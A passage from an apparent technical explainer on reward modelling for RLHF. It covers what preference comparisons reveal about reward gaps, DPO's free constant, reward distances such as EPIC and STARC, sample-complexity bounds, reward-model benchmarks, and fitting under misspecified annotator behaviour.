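| Noiseless choices | A over B over C | A over B over C |
| Noisy choice of A over B | 73% | 99.99% |
| Noisy choice of B over C | 99.99% | 73% |
| Value of B for certain | 9 | 1 |
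| Value of an even gamble on A or C | 5 | 5 |

Noiseless choices cannot distinguish the two sets, because A is first and C last in both. Yet the sets imply different choices between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. That choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between the options (cardinal information), while noiseless choices reveal only their order (ordinal information). Noisy choices provide the cardinal information because the rate of mistakes depends on the size of the gap.

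Such gambles arise whenever an action's results are uncertain. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an AI system choosing between a risky action, which usually turns out well but is occasionally catastrophic, and a safe one with mediocre results. Skalse and colleagues likewise conclude that noiseless comparisons cannot always identify the best policy when the environment involves chance.

The gaps between rewards can matter even when a language model only has to pick responses. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives answer A under both sets of rewards. But with a penalty weight λ of 5 and a reference policy that gives each answer a third of the time, the best policy gives B 42% of the time under the first set and 13% under the second.

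The mistakes help only if their frequency depends on the reward gap. An annotator who picks the worse option in 10% of comparisons, however large the gap, reveals only the order. The advantage also relies heavily on unlimited data. At a gap of 9, an annotator picks the worse answer about once in 8,100 comparisons, so nobody would see enough mistakes to measure the gap directly.

Choices between lotteries also reveal the size of the gaps between rewards, even if annotators never make mistakes. If A, B and C have rewards of 10, 9 and 0, an annotator is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A 90% of the time and C otherwise. If the rewards are 10, 1 and 0, the gamble needs to give A only 10% of the time. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's method from the previous section, and Theorem 3.12 expresses its free constant and scale factor in terms of step-by-step rewards.

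Sometimes the structure of an environment also lets comparisons determine the ratio of rewards. In the proof of Theorem 3.10, one environment has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives a return of 1 + γ, the same as taking the second once. An annotator's indifference between these two options fixes the ratio of the rewards but not their overall scale. In a second environment, only one transition has a nonzero reward, and any positive value for it would produce the same choices.

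Neural networks can also estimate gaps that the choices do not determine. Kaufmann and colleagues trained small networks on simulated comparisons, including some in which the better item always won. Even on these noiseless choices, the gaps predicted by the standard Bradley–Terry method correlated with the true gaps better than chance. They explain that networks tend to give similar items similar scores, which limits how the gaps can vary. As with scores across prompts, this helpful tendency comes from the network, so a theorem about the data cannot guarantee it.

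### Which ambiguities change the policy?

In standard RLHF, the best policy under the KL penalty gives each response the probability π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x). Adding c(x) to every reward for a prompt multiplies both exp(r(x, y)/λ) and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/λ), which cancels. The free constant for each prompt therefore doesn't change this policy, although it mattered for selecting data across prompts.

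This works only if all the responses to a prompt belong to one cluster. Suppose a prompt has four responses, and annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. Rewards of 1, 0, 5 and 4 for A, B, C and D then fit the data as well as rewards of 1, 0, −5 and −6. If the reference policy gives all four responses equally often and λ = 1, the best policy gives C or D over 98% of the time under the first set of rewards and under 1% of the time under the second.

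Multiplying all rewards by a has the same effect on the policy as dividing λ by a. Suppose the annotators' β is 2 and the reward model assumes 1. The learned rewards for A, B and C are then 4, 2 and 0, and setting λ to 1 gives the policy that the true rewards would give at 0.5. With the reference probabilities used earlier (10%, 30% and 60%), the policy gives A 66% of the time instead of 34%. I doubt this matters much on its own, because developers usually choose λ by trying several values and looking at the results. It would be harder to handle a β that varied from prompt to prompt, because no single λ could correct for that.

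### How direct preference optimisation uses the free constant

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) depends on the constant being free. Solving the formula for π_opt for the reward gives, as before, λ log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is λ log Z(x), which is awkward because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Dropping it gives another reward in the same group, and the Bradley–Terry model becomes

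P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(λ log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − λ log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))).

This expression contains the policy but no reward.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that this loses nothing, as long as the reference policy gives every response some probability. Two rewards are in the same group if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and each group contains exactly one reward of the form λ log(π/π_ref). For π to be a proper policy, its probabilities must add up to 1, which means that

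Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) = 1,

where the sum runs over all responses y. Adding a constant c to the rewards multiplies the left side by exp(c/λ), so exactly one constant makes the equation true. With λ = 1 and the same reference probabilities, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give a sum of 2.15, which has a logarithm of 0.77. Subtracting 0.77 gives 1.23, 0.23 and −0.77. Starting from 12, 11 and 10 leads to the same three numbers.

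With unlimited comparisons that connect all the responses to each prompt, DPO therefore has the same optimum as fitting a reward model and then maximising the penalised reward. The constant can still affect training. According to Rafailov and colleagues, reinforcement learning can become unstable without subtracting a suitable baseline from the reward. Some earlier projects used the score of a human-written answer as the baseline, but DPO doesn't need one.

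### When the environment changes

So far, we have assumed that developers use the reward in the environment where they learned it. But they often train a robot in simulation and then use it in the real world, where the same actions have somewhat different results. Skalse and colleagues show that an ambiguity in the reward that has no effect in the first environment can become unlimited in the second.

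Suppose a robot can cross a frozen river. The true reward is 10 for reaching the far bank and −10 for falling in. In the simulation each happens half the time, so crossing is worth 0 on average. A learned reward with the two numbers swapped also gives an average of 0. If the real robot has better grip and reaches the bank 90% of the time, the true average is 8, but the average under the learned reward is −8.

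Skalse and colleagues use the name S′-redistribution for any change to the reward that preserves the average immediate reward of each action in each state, because such a change moves reward between the possible next states s′. Their Theorem 4.2 concerns all actions whose results have different probabilities in the two environments. For any choice of average rewards for these actions in the new environment, some reward function produces exactly those averages there and still matches the true reward's averages in the old one. In the proof, each action gives two equations, one per environment, which always have a common solution because the two sets of probabilities differ. For instance, crossing is worth −100 on the real river if the reward is −125 for the bank and 125 for the water.

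For small changes, the theorem is less alarming than it looks, because it puts no limit on the size of the rewards. If the chance of reaching the bank rises only from 50% to 51%, a learned reward needs values of −400 and 400 to make crossing worth −8. If rewards are between −10 and 10 and average 0 in the simulation, the new average must be within 0.2 of zero.

The result applies to data sources that are unaffected by S′-redistribution, such as demonstrations under the usual models of demonstrators, whose behaviour depends on the average reward of an action. It doesn't apply to comparisons of trajectories, because annotators can see whether the robot reached the bank or fell in, and their choices reveal a separate reward for each outcome. However, comparisons don't determine the rewards of unreachable transitions. If the simulated ice never broke, the learned reward for falling in could be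 anything, which would matter once the robot was on ice that could break.

Potential shaping can also change the optimal policies if the discount rate changes. It preserves them in any environment only while the rate stays the same. At γ = 0.5, the original reward for the courier robot favours direct delivery by 6 to 5, but the first shaped reward favours the depot by 9 to 6 because it still puts all 9 points on the trip there.

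Much of this depends on the definition of a reward. Skalse and colleagues let it depend on the state, the action and the next state. Many researchers let it depend only on the state and the action, which rules out S′-redistribution because reward can no longer be moved between next states. The demonstrations would then determine a reward of 0 for crossing the river, which would be wrong on the real river, where crossing is worth 8. The narrower definition removes the ambiguity by assuming that the result of an action doesn't affect its reward, and Skalse and colleagues caution that this may not be true.

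A reward model that scores a whole response to a prompt has no next state either. For language models, the nearest equivalent of a new environment is a new kind of prompt or response. If annotators have compared only poems, the data do not constrain the scores of computer programs, and those scores depend entirely on how the network generalises.

### What other data can remove

By Theorem 4.1, two data sources together leave strictly less ambiguity than either alone if each separates some rewards that the other cannot. This is because any reward that fits both sources must fit the first, but at least one reward that fits the first doesn't fit the second.

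Skalse and colleagues give the example of Q-values, the expected returns from taking each action in each state and then following some policy. Q-values rule out potential shaping but not S′-redistribution, while scores for whole trajectories rule out S′-redistribution but not all potential shaping. Most data sources have similar ambiguities within one environment, so the researchers see more promise in collecting data from several. In the frozen-river simulation, the bank and the water are equally likely, and the data show that their rewards average to 0. Data from the real river, where the probabilities are 90% and 10%, would show that the rewards average to 8. Only a reward of 10 for the bank and −10 for the water satisfies both conditions.

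The obvious way to learn the constants between prompts is to also have each response rated on a common scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. One version learned only the differences between ratings for the same prompt, while another also learned each prompt's average rating. Among models with 1.7 billion parameters, the first ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), but the second was better at selecting responses across prompts, and the ones it selected had ratings 0.12 points higher on average. A control with the average ratings shuffled between prompts did about as badly as the first version, so the improvement came from the correct averages. It is unclear whether this improvement helps later training, as a preliminary test found no difference between language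 models fine-tuned on data selected with and without the prompts' constants.

When annotators' choices contain no noise, information about the strength of their preferences can make up for its absence. If an annotator who never errs prefers A to B and B to C, the choices fit rewards of 10, 9 and 0 as well as rewards of 10, 1 and 0. Knowing that the preference for B over C is the stronger one rules out the second set. Kaufmann and colleagues estimate strength from response times, because people tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference. They rank comparisons only within groups, such as those by one annotator, since some people are always quicker than others. In simulations, their method matched standard Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data.

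Richer reward models need information beyond comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a model that gives each response a normal distribution of rewards, with its own mean and standard deviation, to represent disagreement about how good it is. Comparisons alone cannot determine both. For example, doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves every choice probability the same. The paper proposes also asking annotators about each response separately, to learn how likely its reward is to exceed each of two fixed thresholds. If a response exceeds a threshold of 0 with probability 84% and a threshold of 2 with probability 50%, its mean must be 2 and its standard deviation about 2. The thresholds fix the origin and scale of the rewards, provided that annotators apply them the same way to every response.

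## How is the error of a learned reward measured, and what does limited data leave open?

Subtracting true rewards from learned ones can overstate or understate the error. If answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and a reward model scores them 12, 11 and 10, subtraction gives an error of 10 on every answer, yet both sets of numbers predict the same choices and lead to the same policy. Learned rewards of 0, 0.001 and 0.002 are within 0.002 of true rewards of 0.002, 0.001 and 0, but they put the answers in reverse order. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, reject plain subtraction for both reasons. A useful measure has to treat equivalent rewards as the same before making any comparison.

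Assume again that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with β = 1. All the error then comes from the data or from the reward model.

### Accuracy and annotator agreement

Most developers report accuracy, which is how often the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score on held-out comparisons. Computing accuracy does not require knowing R*, and the result does not change if a constant is added to all rewards for a prompt or if all rewards are multiplied by a positive number. But accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot distinguish rewards of 10, 9 and 0 for three responses from rewards of 10, 1 and 0.

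Even the true reward predicts well under 100% of annotators' choices, because they sometimes pick the worse answer. If three answers have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a perfect reward model predicts 78% of choices, averaged over the three pairs.

The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which puts the highest accuracy a reward model could reach in predicting their choices anywhere from 73% to 84%, depending on how their disagreement was spread across pairs. Suppose a share p of annotators prefer the more popular response in a pair. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the best possible model, which always picks the more popular response, matches a single annotator with probability p. If p is the same for every pair, 73% agreement implies that p, and so the highest possible accuracy, is 84%. If annotators are instead unanimous on 46%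 of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they also agree 73% of the time, but no model can exceed 73%. The InstructGPT reward models, at 72%, could therefore have been anywhere from 1 to 12 points below the highest possible accuracy.

The ceiling also depends on who supplies the test labels. If p is 84% and the test uses the majority vote of three annotators, the ceiling rises to 93%. A test with verifiable answers, as in mathematics, has no such ceiling.

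Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is very common. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four AI judges rated whether legal answers were faithful to their sources, and pairs of judges agreed 84.3% of the time. But 86% of the answers received the label "fully supported", so judges who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree at least 74% of the time. For comparisons shown in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so the contractors' 73% agreement is further above chance than the judges' 84.3%.

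Agreement also varies between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of noisy labels in public preference datasets ranges from minor to nearly 50%, the level at which labels would be random. Such estimates need care because, under the Bradley–Terry model, labels favoring the worse answer are also evidence about the size of the reward gap between the answers. In datasets with several labels per comparison, such as MultiPref and HelpSteer3, researchers can estimate p for each pair from the share of votes for each answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* trains on these vote shares instead of single choices.

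### Measures that depend on the size of the gaps

One measure of a learned reward's error is cross-entropy, the training loss, on held-out comparisons. Another is the squared error between the learned reward difference r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂) and the true difference R*(y₁) − R*(y₂), which doesn't change if a constant is added to all rewards for a prompt. The Pearson distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between learned and true rewards. It is 0 when the two rewards differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor, and 1 when they are perfectly negatively correlated.

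The table applies all four measures to answers with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, averaging the first three over the three pairs.

| Learned rewards | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Squared error on differences | Pearson distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 11, 10 | 78% | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 78% | 0.61 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 0.1, 0 | 78% | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 22% | 1.33 | 8 | 1 |

Rewards of 4, 2 and 0 make the model overconfident, which raises cross-entropy and squared error, but developers can correct this by doubling the penalty weight λ. Rewards of 2, 0.1 and 0 give lower cross-entropy and squared error, but changing λ cannot restore the difference between B and C. Which error is worse depends on how developers use the reward.

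Kaufmann and colleagues' Pearson Distance Correlation is meant to measure the reward gaps between items separately from their order. It correlates the absolute true and predicted gaps across random pairs of items. For true rewards of 10, 9 and 0 and learned rewards of 10, 1 and 0, the order is perfect but the correlation is only 0.31. A reward model with every sign reversed would score 1, so the measure makes sense only alongside accuracy.

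Cross-entropy is insensitive to errors in large reward gaps. Choice probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, but they imply reward gaps of 4.6 and 6.9. If the true probability is 0.999 and the model predicts 0.99, its cross-entropy is 0.007 above the minimum. The same 2.3-point error at a true gap of 0 would raise it by 0.56, about 80 times as much. A reward model can therefore have nearly perfect cross-entropy and still badly misestimate the reward gap on pairs with an obvious winner. Squared error would weight both errors equally, but calculating it requires knowing R*.

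### EPIC and DARD

With trajectories, equivalent rewards can also differ by potential shaping, which moves reward between steps without changing the best policy. Researchers used to avoid this problem by training a policy on r̂ and measuring its true return. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that a poor result may come from the training algorithm and a good result from luck. For example, suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The policy goes to A, so the test detects no error. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the state the user likes least.

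Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares the rewards directly. It first replaces each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are independent random states and A is a random action. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, the first term falls by 1 and −R(s, A, S′) rises by 1, so the change cancels. The same happens for s′. EPIC then takes the Pearson distance between the two results over a chosen distribution of transitions.

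Gleave and colleagues proved that, if R_A is the true reward, the return lost by following the best policy for R_B is at most

16K‖R_A‖₂ D_EPIC(R_A, R_B)/(1 − γ).

Here ‖R_A‖₂ is the typical size of the true reward, and K limits how much more often any transition occurs under the two best policies than under the chosen distribution. With K = 10 and γ = 0.9, the distance is multiplied by 1,600‖R_A‖₂, so the bound guarantees little unless the distance is tiny.

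Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that, because EPIC uses random states, it compares rewards on impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward has no training data for these transitions, so its scores for them are arbitrary. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) instead draws next states from a model of the environment. In simulations of navigation and a robotic arm, it predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did. However, DARD has no proven bound on regret, and one term in its formula can still use impossible transitions.

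### How STARC works

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances for one given environment. Each of them follows three steps:

1. Remove the differences that do not affect how the reward ranks policies. These are potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between possible next states while preserving the average for each action. One formula for this is c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)], where S′ is the actual random next state and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy.
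2. Divide the result by a measure of its size, such as the difference between the highest and lowest expected returns of any policy. This removes the scale. If the result is zero everywhere, leave it alone.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards, for example as the square root of the summed squared differences.

The courier robot from the previous section can deliver directly or stop at a depot first. Here γ = 0.9, and the fixed policy chooses each route half the time.

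| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards: start to depot, start to finish, depot to finish | 0, 6, 10 | 9, 6, 0 |
| V at the start and at the depot | 7.5 and 10 | 7.5 and 0 |
| After step 1 | 1.5, −1.5, 0 | 1.5, −1.5, 0 |
| After step 2 (returns range from 6 to 9) | 0.5, −0.5, 0 | 0.5, −0.5, 0 |

The distance is 0, as it should be. If the learned reward instead gave 12 for direct delivery, step 2 would produce −0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the distance would be 1.4.

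Skalse and colleagues proved two results that link this distance to regret. Write J₁ and J₂ for the expected returns under rewards R₁ and R₂, and let R₂ rate policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

where the constant U depends on the environment and on which STARC distance d one uses. So if someone switches from π₁ to π₂ because the learned reward recommends it, the distance limits the true loss as a share of all the return at stake. In the other direction, there is always some such pair of policies for which the loss is at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂), with another constant L > 0. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties can differ from STARC only within constant factors.

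The bound covers all pairs of policies, which matters because training rarely reaches the best one. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 10, 9 and 0 and learned rewards of 10, 1 and 0. A is best under both, so comparing only the best policies shows no regret. But always giving B has the same learned value, 1, as giving A 10% of the time and C otherwise. The true values of these two policies are 9 and 1, so switching from the first to the second would lose 80% of the true reward range.

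EPIC lacks such a guarantee because its bound depends on the size of the reward, not on the range of returns. In the simulated frozen river from the previous section, rewards of 10 and −10 are large but average to zero, so swapping them changes no policy's expected return. STARC treats the two versions as the same, while EPIC does not. EPIC's distinction is more useful if the robot may later cross a river with firmer ice, where the swap would change expected returns. STARC would detect this difference only if the researcher recalculated it for the new river.

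In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. Estimating the distance from samples was less successful. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimate was 0.90 for two rewards that differed only by potential shaping, when it should have been 0, and 1.71 for an exactly opposite reward. Sampling noise inflated all the estimates, but they still ranked the rewards in the expected order. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of samples that contain few of the possible transitions.

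Computing any of these distances requires the true reward, so they are mainly useful in proofs and controlled experiments. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a reward model trained on a very large dataset as a substitute. By the triangle inequality, the distance from r̂ to R* is at most the distance from r̂ to the substitute plus the distance from the substitute to R*, but for language models nobody knows the second distance.

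### A bound for a limited number of comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, ask how close n comparisons can bring r̂ to R*. They assume a linear reward, θ·φ(x, y). The features φ are a fixed list of d numbers that describe the prompt and response, such as the activations in a language model's last layer, and θ holds the weights to learn. The true reward must have this form too, with weights θ*. If no feature vector is longer than L and no weight vector longer than B, then for any ε > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, the usual training method finds weights θ̂ such that

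‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+εI) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/(κ²n) + εB²).

Here Σ is the average of ΔΔᵀ over the compared pairs, where Δ is the difference between the two responses' features, and I is the identity matrix. C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, and

κ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)).

(Zhu and colleagues write γ for κ, which has nothing to do with the discount rate.)

When ε is close to 0, the square of the left side is the average squared error on reward differences, taken over the pairs in the data. On the right, n is under a square root, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The number of features, d, is often large. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and 8,192 for one with 70 billion. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% has little effect by comparison, since it adds only 3.9 to d.

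**Coverage.** On the left side, an error in a given direction counts more the more the compared pairs differ in that direction. Suppose a reward has two features, correctness and politeness, and the responses in each pair differ by 1 in a single feature, which is correctness in 99% of pairs and politeness in the other 1%. If the right side of the bound is 0.1, the weight on correctness can be off by about 0.1, but the weight on politeness can be off by 1, because its squared error counts about a hundredth as much. If no pair differs in politeness, the comparisons put no limit on that weight. The ε terms keep the formula valid in this case, but they only reflect the prior assumption that no weight vector is longer than B.

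Features that always change together cause the same problem. If the more correct response in each pair is also more polite by the same amount, then weights of 2 on correctness and 0 on politeness fit the data as well as weights of 0 and 2. The two reward models would be equally accurate on all such pairs but score a polite, wrong answer very differently. If every response has its own feature, poor coverage produces the disconnected clusters described in the previous section. More labels on the same kinds of pairs do not help, so Zhu and colleagues suggest asking annotators about pairs whose feature differences the existing data cover worst.

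**The range of rewards.** The constant κ is the slope of the logistic curve at a reward gap of LB. Comparisons give estimates of choice probabilities, and an error in a probability p is converted into an error in the reward gap by dividing by the slope of the curve at that gap, p(1 − p). The table shows how many comparisons of a single pair are needed to estimate its gap with a standard error of about 0.5.

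| True gap | Choice probability | Slope | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 38 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 404 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.0010 | 4,004 |

A hundred annotators would all pick the better answer 37% of the time if the reward gap were 4.6 and 90% of the time if it were 6.9, so a unanimous vote is weak evidence for one gap over the other. The number of annotators needed to tell such gaps apart grows roughly as e^gap. The theorem requires even more data because it applies the smallest slope to every pair and then squares it. Raising LB from 1 to 5 multiplies the required comparisons by about 875. (Rewards between −LB and LB can differ by as much as 2LB, and the paper's corresponding theorem for rankings uses 2LB.) Real datasets with many close pairs should need fewer comparisons than the theorem requires, but the number needed for lopsided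 pairs does grow exponentially with the gap.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with a KL penalty, training a policy within ε of the best one takes on the order of 1/ε comparisons, where older results required 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, that means 100 comparisons instead of 10,000, times a constant. Others had already shown this for the Bradley–Terry model using more cautious estimates, and Wu and colleagues reach the same rate with the plain fitted reward. Fewer comparisons are enough because the policy's loss under the penalty depends on the square of the reward error, not because the reward is easier to learn. Their analysis assumes that all true rewards are between 0 and 1, which rules out the large gaps that make κ so small.

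Annotators' mistakes reveal the size of the reward gaps when data is unlimited, but when labels are few, each mistake also makes the order harder to learn. In simulations with small neural networks, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that corrupting the comparisons more heavily led to higher regret.

### Estimation error and approximation error

The linear theorem covers only estimation error, because it assumes that some θ* reproduces the true reward exactly. Let r° be the best reward in the chosen class, meaning the one that training would find with unlimited comparisons. Then, after fixing the free constants,

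R* − r̂ = (R* − r°) + (r° − r̂).

The first bracket is approximation error in the narrow sense, and the second is estimation error.

Suppose annotators like medium-length answers best, so that short, medium and long answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 0. A reward model that is linear in length can only score longer answers higher, score them lower, or score all answers the same. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting weight is 0, so the model predicts that annotators choose the medium answer over either of the others 50% of the time, when they actually do so 73% of the time. Adding squared length as a second feature removes this approximation error but doubles d, which increases the estimation error for a given number of labels.

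Large neural networks probably have little approximation error on the kinds of responses that annotators compare. However, they can express so many functions that, when data is limited, the one they learn depends partly on the starting weights and the training process.

### Equally accurate reward models disagree

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then trained five reward models from each version, for a total of 25 per task and size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

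The researchers then had reward models pick the best of 16 responses to a prompt. Two models from different pretraining runs picked different responses more than half the time. Free constants cannot explain this, because they shift the scores of all 16 responses to a prompt equally. Some of the picks may have been near-ties, but models from other pretraining runs also scored the winning response significantly lower than the model that picked it. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, and this difference remained with larger models.

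*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten separate scoring layers on the same data, all on top of one frozen small Gemma model, and found that their scores still varied. Across four sets of test prompts, the variance of the ten scores for a response averaged more than 4. But raw scores include each model's free constants and scale, so some of this variation may have no effect on rankings.

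The base model can also affect the learned reward more systematically. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared how Gemma- and Llama-based reward models score words about agency, such as "choice", and words about communion, such as "families". More preference data reduced the difference between the Gemma- and Llama-based models, but a clear gap remained in a pair trained on over 630,000 preferences. The training method for that pair deliberately preserves features of the base model, which may have widened the gap.

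*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for biases that a short added prefix can trigger. The base models differed before preference training, but the reward models built on them converged to similar biases. Coverage could explain both results, though neither study tested this. The preference data may determine the reward for features that often differ between the compared responses, while the base model determines it for other features.

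### What benchmarks add

Benchmarks test reward models on prompts outside their training data. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used one, pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder because it uses mostly new human prompts and, in most categories, one right answer among four, so that guessing scores 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Its Ties category also tests reward gaps without needing R*. For a request such as "Name a color of the rainbow", a model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong should exceed the spread among the right answers.

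Two reward models from the developer Skywork had almost the same average but different strengths:

| RewardBench 2 category | Qwen3-4B version | Gemma-2-27B version |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 75.5 | 75.3 |
| Factuality | 77.4 | 76.7 |
| Precise instructions | 46.3 | 37.5 |
| Mathematics | 73.2 | 67.2 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 96.9 |
| Focus | 96.6 | 91.7 |
| Ties | 67.4 | 81.8 |

How well a benchmark predicts a reward model's usefulness depends on how the model is used. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of the responses each model picked from 16 candidates. For reinforcement learning, the score identified poor reward models but hardly distinguished among the decent ones. Some high-scoring models gave bad results because they came from a different base model than the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*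 (2024) had found that, among the best models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training.

A reward model's score can also depend on the prompt template used in the test. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models on moral judgments about which of two situations is better. The models scored between 42% and 59% with one template and between 69% and 79% with another. Random guessing would score 50%.

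## What does the reward model learn when annotators do not choose as assumed?

Real annotators skim, hurry and have habits, so their choices never follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Training still settles on one particular reward as labels accumulate, and statisticians call a limit of this kind pseudo-true. Let q_ij be the probability that annotators choose response i over response j, and let ρ_ij be the share of all comparisons that involve this pair. The pseudo-true reward r† is the r that minimises

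−Σ ρ_ij [q_ij log σ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − q_ij) log σ(r_j − r_i)].

This is the usual cross-entropy loss with unlimited labels. More labels of the same kind change neither the q's nor the ρ's, so they bring the learned reward closer to r†, whether or not r† resembles R*. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls the pseudo-true value "the actual target of the fitting procedure under misspecification". The gaps of 0.86 and 1.72 calculated earlier, for annotators who answer at random 10% of the time, are an example of such a target.

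In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that r† also minimises the average KL divergence between the real and predicted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compare it. They then simulated two sets of annotators with the same r†, only one of which followed the Bradley–Terry model. As comparisons increased from 128 to 131,072, the learned rewards approached r† in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the annotators who followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the others.

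### Differences that are hard to see

How far r† is from the true reward depends on how annotators depart from the assumed model. In Xing's model of limited attention, introduced earlier, the log-odds of choosing response i over response j are

ℓ_ij = η_ij + β_ij(R*_i − R*_j),

with attention β_ij and other pulls η_ij. Attention varies from pair to pair because some differences are easier to notice than others. Anyone can see that an answer is incoherent, but noticing that a fluent answer is subtly misleading takes work. The idea comes from an economic theory called rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the cost of gathering information for it. In the simplest version β is 1 divided by that cost. Xing uses the theory as motivation for the formula and does not derive the formula from it in general.

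Suppose A, B and C are three solutions to a mathematics problem, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. B and C use the same method, so an annotator who compares them quickly spots the mistake in C. A uses a different method. An annotator would have to work through both solutions to see that A is better than B or C, and most annotators don't. Nothing else affects their choices, so every η is 0. The log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. The corresponding values of β are ε, ε/2 and 5ε.

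### The cycle test

Before asking which reward training would learn here, we can check whether any reward fits these choices. Xing proves that one does, for responses connected by comparisons, if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle. For three responses, that means

ℓ_AB + ℓ_BC + ℓ_CA = 0.

If every ℓ_ij equals r_i − r_j, the sum is (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A), which is zero. Conversely, if all cycles sum to zero, we can give one response a score of 0 and score every other response by adding up the log-odds along a path from it to that first response. Any two such paths give the same total, so the scores are consistent.

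In the example, the sum is ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no reward fits. If β were the same for every pair, the sum would be β times the sum of the reward gaps, which is always zero.

### Every majority right, and the ranking wrong

Developers fit the Bradley–Terry model without running this test. When all the choice probabilities are fairly close to 50%, the fitted reward has a simple approximation. The logistic curve is almost straight there, σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4, so minimising cross-entropy is nearly the same as minimising the weighted squared error on the log-odds,

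Σ ρ_ij (ℓ_ij − (r_i − r_j))².

In matrix form the solution is

r† ≈ (MᵀWM)⁺MᵀWℓ.

Each row of M stands for one compared pair and has a 1 for the first response, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere. W is a diagonal matrix of the shares ρ_ij, and ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which here returns the solution whose scores sum to zero. This is a projection that replaces the observed log-odds with the nearest log-odds that pass the cycle test. If no log-odds exceed ε in absolute value, the approximation error is of order ε³.

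Now apply it to the three solutions, comparing each pair equally often and setting r_C = 0. We need the r_A and r_B that minimise

(ε − (r_A − r_B))² + (ε − r_A)² + (5ε − r_B)².

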